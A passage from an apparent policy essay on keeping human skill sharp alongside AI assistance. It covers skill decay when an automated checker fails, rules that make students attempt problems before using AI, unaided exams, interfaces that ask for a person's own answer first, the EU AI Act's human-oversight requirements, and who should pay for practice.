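When the best checker fails, the staff who had it catch only slightly more errors than people with no special training, who would catch about 13%. They recover most of the difference within ten periods because the organisation starts retraining them at once. But Gan and Gan don't specify how long a period is, so the recovery could take ten months or ten years.

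Averaged over working periods and outages, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors (8.8%) than the one with the weakest (15.0%). So letting skill decline could be reasonable if errors are equally common at all times. It is a worse choice if the same event both disables the checker and causes errors, or if an attacker can wait for an outage.

Gan and Gan also calculate the cost of a skill floor, which requires that staff always be able to catch at least half of the errors without the checker. Organisations with the weakest and middle checkers pay nothing extra, because their staff already keep enough skill. The organisation with the best checker pays about 15% more, which raises its cost per period from 0.70 to 0.81, still well below the 1.20 that the organisation with the middle checker pays. In this example, an organisation can therefore buy a better checker, keep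 its people in practice and still save money.

Retraining people after the checker fails is a poor substitute for a reserve, because training takes time. Suppose staff need a skill of 1, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. Before then they have to make four decisions, one immediately and one in each of the next three periods. If they start with a skill of exactly 1, they have 0.90 at the second decision, 0.81 at the third and 0.729 at the fourth. To have 1 left at the fourth, they must start with

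1 / 0.9³ = 1.372.

If training took eight periods to help, they would need to start with about 2.09.

Under the detection formula, staff need a K of 2.46 to catch half of all errors without a checker. If they began an outage at that level, they would catch about 41% of errors by the fourth decision. To catch half throughout, they would have to start with a K of about 3.37, which is enough to catch 60% at the start. The calculation assumes they get no useful practice during the outage and nobody is already in training, so the true requirement could be lower.

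An organisation can also reduce the skill it needs by being more cautious during an outage. If the staff who had the best checker flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. It could also use a second checker or postpone decisions, though a hospital can't postpone treating a patient with sepsis the way a software company can often postpone an update.

To measure how well staff catch errors, Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in work that people have already verified, then testing staff with and without the checker. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the test could distinguish staff who catch half of the errors from staff who catch 90%. It couldn't reliably detect the skill lost in a single period, so an organisation would need to combine results from many people or wait longer between tests. The test also only measures whether people can catch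 the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

### Letting students try first

Schools have to build skills that students don't have yet. Students seem to learn when they do the mental work themselves, so a natural rule is that they must attempt a problem before asking AI about it.

The argument for this rule comes from research on *productive failure*, in which learners struggle with a problem before anyone explains it. The struggle may bring relevant knowledge to mind and help them see what they are missing. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found moderate benefits from learning through failure.

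The evidence on whether people should work alone before using AI is mixed. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people who had enough time reasoned better if they worked alone before getting access to a language model. Under time pressure, people did better with access from the start. In the Berlin trial, making students wait ten minutes for the AI tutor seemed to reduce their gains. But they spent that time reading, which may not help in the same way as attempting a problem.

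*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested a gentler approach using logic puzzles. People asked a simulated AI assistant for help more often when asking cost less, and those who asked did worse after the assistant was gone. This suggests that a small cost or delay could encourage people to think for themselves. But people chose whether to ask, so those who did may already have been worse at the puzzles.

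Leaving students to struggle is not enough, because they also need feedback they can use after an attempt. Fan describes a trial with 968 people by Kumar and colleagues, in which people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large effect. In another trial, by Alsaiari and colleagues, students given direct advice by AI had about three times the odds of revising their work as students given only prompts to reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the prompts.

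In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, Fourie (2026) recommends a similar order for scholars, who would write their own account of the problem before letting AI help with the language. Fourie worries that an author who starts from a generated draft will judge every other idea against it, although nobody has tested this on scholars. The advice preserves AI's benefits for people writing in a second language. In Fourie's example, such a researcher takes three hours to write a page of English, while a native speaker takes one. AI can remove most of that difference without doing the researcher's thinking.

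Students also seem to like the idea. In *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026), student groups reasoned together before consulting AI at two set points, and 90% of students thought the timing of AI use mattered at least sometimes. Their opinion is weak evidence that they learned more, since the Turkish students misjudged their own learning.

The main drawback of requiring a first attempt is the time it takes, so the rule works worst close to a deadline. Students at home can also easily evade it by typing a few words of nonsense to unlock the AI, or by getting the "first attempt" from a different chatbot. Teachers can enforce the rule in a classroom, but elsewhere they mostly have to persuade students that it is worth following.

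### Examinations without AI

Supervised exams are harder to evade. They let teachers see what students can do unaided, and they may give students a reason to learn. There is good evidence for the first benefit. In the placement tests that Rismanchian and colleagues studied, time spent on word problems fell 11.6% over eleven quarters, but only when students were unsupervised. Supervision therefore seems to have largely kept AI out of the tests.

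It is less clear that exams make students study properly. The same researchers found that students' knowledge had probably declined even though many colleges supervised their placement tests, but students may not have had those tests in mind when they did their homework. In one trial that Contractor and Reyes review, students had an incentive to do well in an exam without AI, but those who had AI while studying still attempted fewer practice questions. They scored about the same as the other students, so the lost practice did no detectable harm. The Turkish students also took an exam without laptops in every session, and many still asked GPT Base for the answer.

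Students may need smaller unaided tests throughout a course, so that they find out early what they can't do. It would also help to test them again some weeks later, because only a delayed test shows what they have retained. Fan cites an experiment with 120 people that included a surprise test 45 days after they studied. Those who had used an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied conventionally.

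In Smith Business Insight's *When AI Agents Are Too Smart for Our Own Good*, the economist Christopher Cotton describes students confidently presenting complex analyses that they don't understand. He wants grades to depend much less on take-home essays and problem sets. But a two-hour exam can't test whether someone can develop an argument over several weeks.

An oral defence avoids this problem, because a student can use AI on a long project and then explain the work without it. The letter in Issues in Science and Technology, which Cotton co-wrote, recommends in-person exams, oral defences and structured reviews of how people reached their decisions. Unlike the viewers of STOC's recorded talks, an examiner can ask why the student rejected another method or what would change if an assumption were false.

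Neither Cotton nor the letter offers evidence that oral exams improve students' unaided reasoning. Giving 200 students a 20-minute exam each would also take one examiner about 67 hours, and adding a second examiner would double the staff time. Students who are nervous or speaking a second language may do worse than they should, and if examiners save time by reusing questions, later students will soon know the answers. Universities could save time by examining a random sample of projects, as long as every student knows they might be chosen.

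### Age limits and national policies

Governments have taken different approaches. In 2025 China's education ministry issued guidelines that bar primary-school pupils from using open-ended AI content generators on their own and allow wider use as pupils get older. The same year, Estonia began AI Leap, a programme that gives upper-secondary students AI tools and trains their teachers. South Korea introduced AI textbooks in March 2025, but in August its parliament removed their status as official textbooks, so schools could treat them as optional materials.

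The argument for an age limit is that young children haven't yet learned the skills that AI would replace. Research on calculators gives this some support, because nine- and ten-year-olds were the only group whose unaided arithmetic seemed to suffer.

But AI seems to have changed study habits mostly among high-school and college students, which Rismanchian and colleagues attribute to these students' greater freedom to use it. If they are right, a ban in primary schools would mostly repeat limits that parents and teachers already set, and it would not cover the students who copy the most answers.

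A limit for teenagers would address more of the problem but would be harder to enforce. Rismanchian and colleagues report that in surveys designed to get honest answers, 20% to 34% of college students admit using AI to cheat. A strict limit would also take away tools that can help, such as the AI tutors that seem to have raised test scores in England and Sierra Leone.

Age is also a rough guide to what someone has learned. Fan points out that people can be experts in one field and beginners in another, like the experienced programmers who had to learn Trio. A school could instead restrict AI for each skill until a student has shown they can do it unaided. A student who can solve equations by hand could use AI to solve them in physics, while a classmate who can't would keep practising. This would be more work for teachers than a single age limit, and nobody seems to have tested it on a large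 scale, but it better fits the evidence about how people learn.

### Interfaces that ask for an answer first

Employers can build a similar rule into software. Designers call features that interrupt automatic acceptance *cognitive forcing functions*. An interface might make doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, or make them wait to see it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

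In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that interfaces that made people think reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations of its advice did. People disliked these interfaces. The benefit was also greater for those who already enjoyed thinking hard, although the people most likely to accept answers without thinking probably need the most help.

The features can also make people reject good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that Buçinca and colleagues' interfaces reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones. How much this matters depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose an interface makes people reject 50% of wrong advice instead of 30%, but also 10% of right advice instead of 5%. If the AI is right in 600 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, people avoid 80 mistakes and make 30 new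 ones. If it is right in 900, they avoid 20 and make 45 new ones. An interface that improves decisions could therefore make them worse once the AI becomes more accurate.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the three forcing features tested reduced the bias from AI recommendations, and people who didn't enjoy effortful thinking again benefited least. The evidence that such features work comes mostly from one-off decisions, whereas people now often work with an agent for hours. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention when they have to approve one step after another. If an agent asked for a first answer at every step, people would probably start typing anything that let them continue.

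Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's has benefits beyond better decisions today. It gives them practice on real cases, while the patient or client still gets the AI's help. It keeps their opinion independent of the machine's, so a disagreement is a useful warning. It also leaves a record of what people can do unaided, which organisations need to detect skill loss and overreliance. An employer could get most of these benefits by asking in a random tenth of cases, which would take much less time and be less annoying.

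People would have to take their first answers seriously, though. A doctor who knows that the AI's diagnosis is about to appear has little reason to think hard, and the record would make the doctor look less skilled than they are. Employers could discuss the cases with staff afterwards, or occasionally withhold the AI's answer when a second doctor is available to check the result. We don't yet know whether this would preserve skill over several years, because experiments on these interfaces have mostly examined decisions made with AI, not what people can do later without it.

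### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies heavily on people being able to oversee AI. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they would be competent if the AI were unavailable.

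Suppose a hospital puts an excellent radiologist in charge of an AI that reads scans. She understands the system, can overrule it and has been trained to resist automation bias. Five years later, she has approved thousands of its readings but read very few scans herself. A court might decide that Article 26 requires her to be competent now, not just when she was appointed. But the hospital has no minimum amount of practice to meet and no test of how well she reads scans without the AI, so the hospital and regulators might not find out that her skill had declined until something went wrong.

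A more detailed rule could copy the reactor regulations' requirements for a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised practice for people who fall short. Gan and Gan suggest setting the minimum by the share of errors people must be able to catch, rather than by hours. This would suit the Act, which covers systems as different as medical devices and software for screening job applicants. A fixed number of hours for all of them would be the kind of quota the FAA advised against.

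Practice alone wouldn't make oversight work, because even a radiologist who reads scans very well unaided can't check 500 an hour. An AI agent can produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that rules and guidelines rarely take into account whether a person can realistically do everything required at each decision. They recommend better interfaces, rotating people between tasks, teaching them to recognise fatigue and making sure they keep their professional skills.

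A badly designed test could also become a formality. A company that writes its own test has a reason to choose easy cases. If a regulator writes one test for all companies, they may train staff to pass it and neglect the unfamiliar cases that staff would face in a real failure. Independent examiners who regularly change the planted errors would reduce both problems, but the examiners would need to understand the work themselves.

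### Who would pay?

Workers have little reason to practice on their own initiative. Cotton compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for them and everyone ends up worse off. Young lawyers might all prefer a firm where everyone had to learn, but each would be at a disadvantage if they were the only one learning.

Employers also have too little reason to pay to keep their staff skilled, especially when other people suffer from their mistakes. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation that uses the middle checker and bears only 30% of the harm keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46. When the checker fails, its staff catch 23% of errors instead of 50%. Making employers liable for more of the harm would help, and would let them choose the cheapest protection, whether practice, a second checker or a delay.

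Even a hospital that is liable for every mistake will pay for less practice than would be best for everyone. Keeping its doctors practised at reasoning without the machine also benefits the hospitals that later hire them, the trainees they teach and the doctors who read about their cases, and the hospital can't charge any of them for it.

A practice floor is easier to maintain when it applies to a whole industry, because no company can undercut its competitors by skipping the practice. Companies will pass some of the cost on to customers, who also benefit from the protection. In Gan and Gan's illustration, moving from the middle checker to the best one saves 0.50 per period, and the floor costs 0.11, about a fifth of that saving. Real organisations could face very different costs, and a floor could burden a small clinic where one doctor does everything.

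Training beginners is a better use of public money, since the benefits spread more widely and a beginner can leave before an employer recovers the cost. Governments could fund supervised places directly, as many already do for doctors. They could also put a levy on firms that automate junior work and give the money to firms that train people, although it would be hard to check how much trainees were learning. Schools and universities would also need money for examiners. Without it, they will be tempted to keep setting take-home work, which is cheap but no longer reliably shows what a student can do.

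Some kinds of practice take so little time that they can begin without a law or a subsidy. A doctor can take a minute or two to write down a diagnosis before opening the AI's, and a hospital can start asking for this tomorrow. Setting aside time to review the cases the doctor got wrong is harder, and a busy hospital will probably cut that first.
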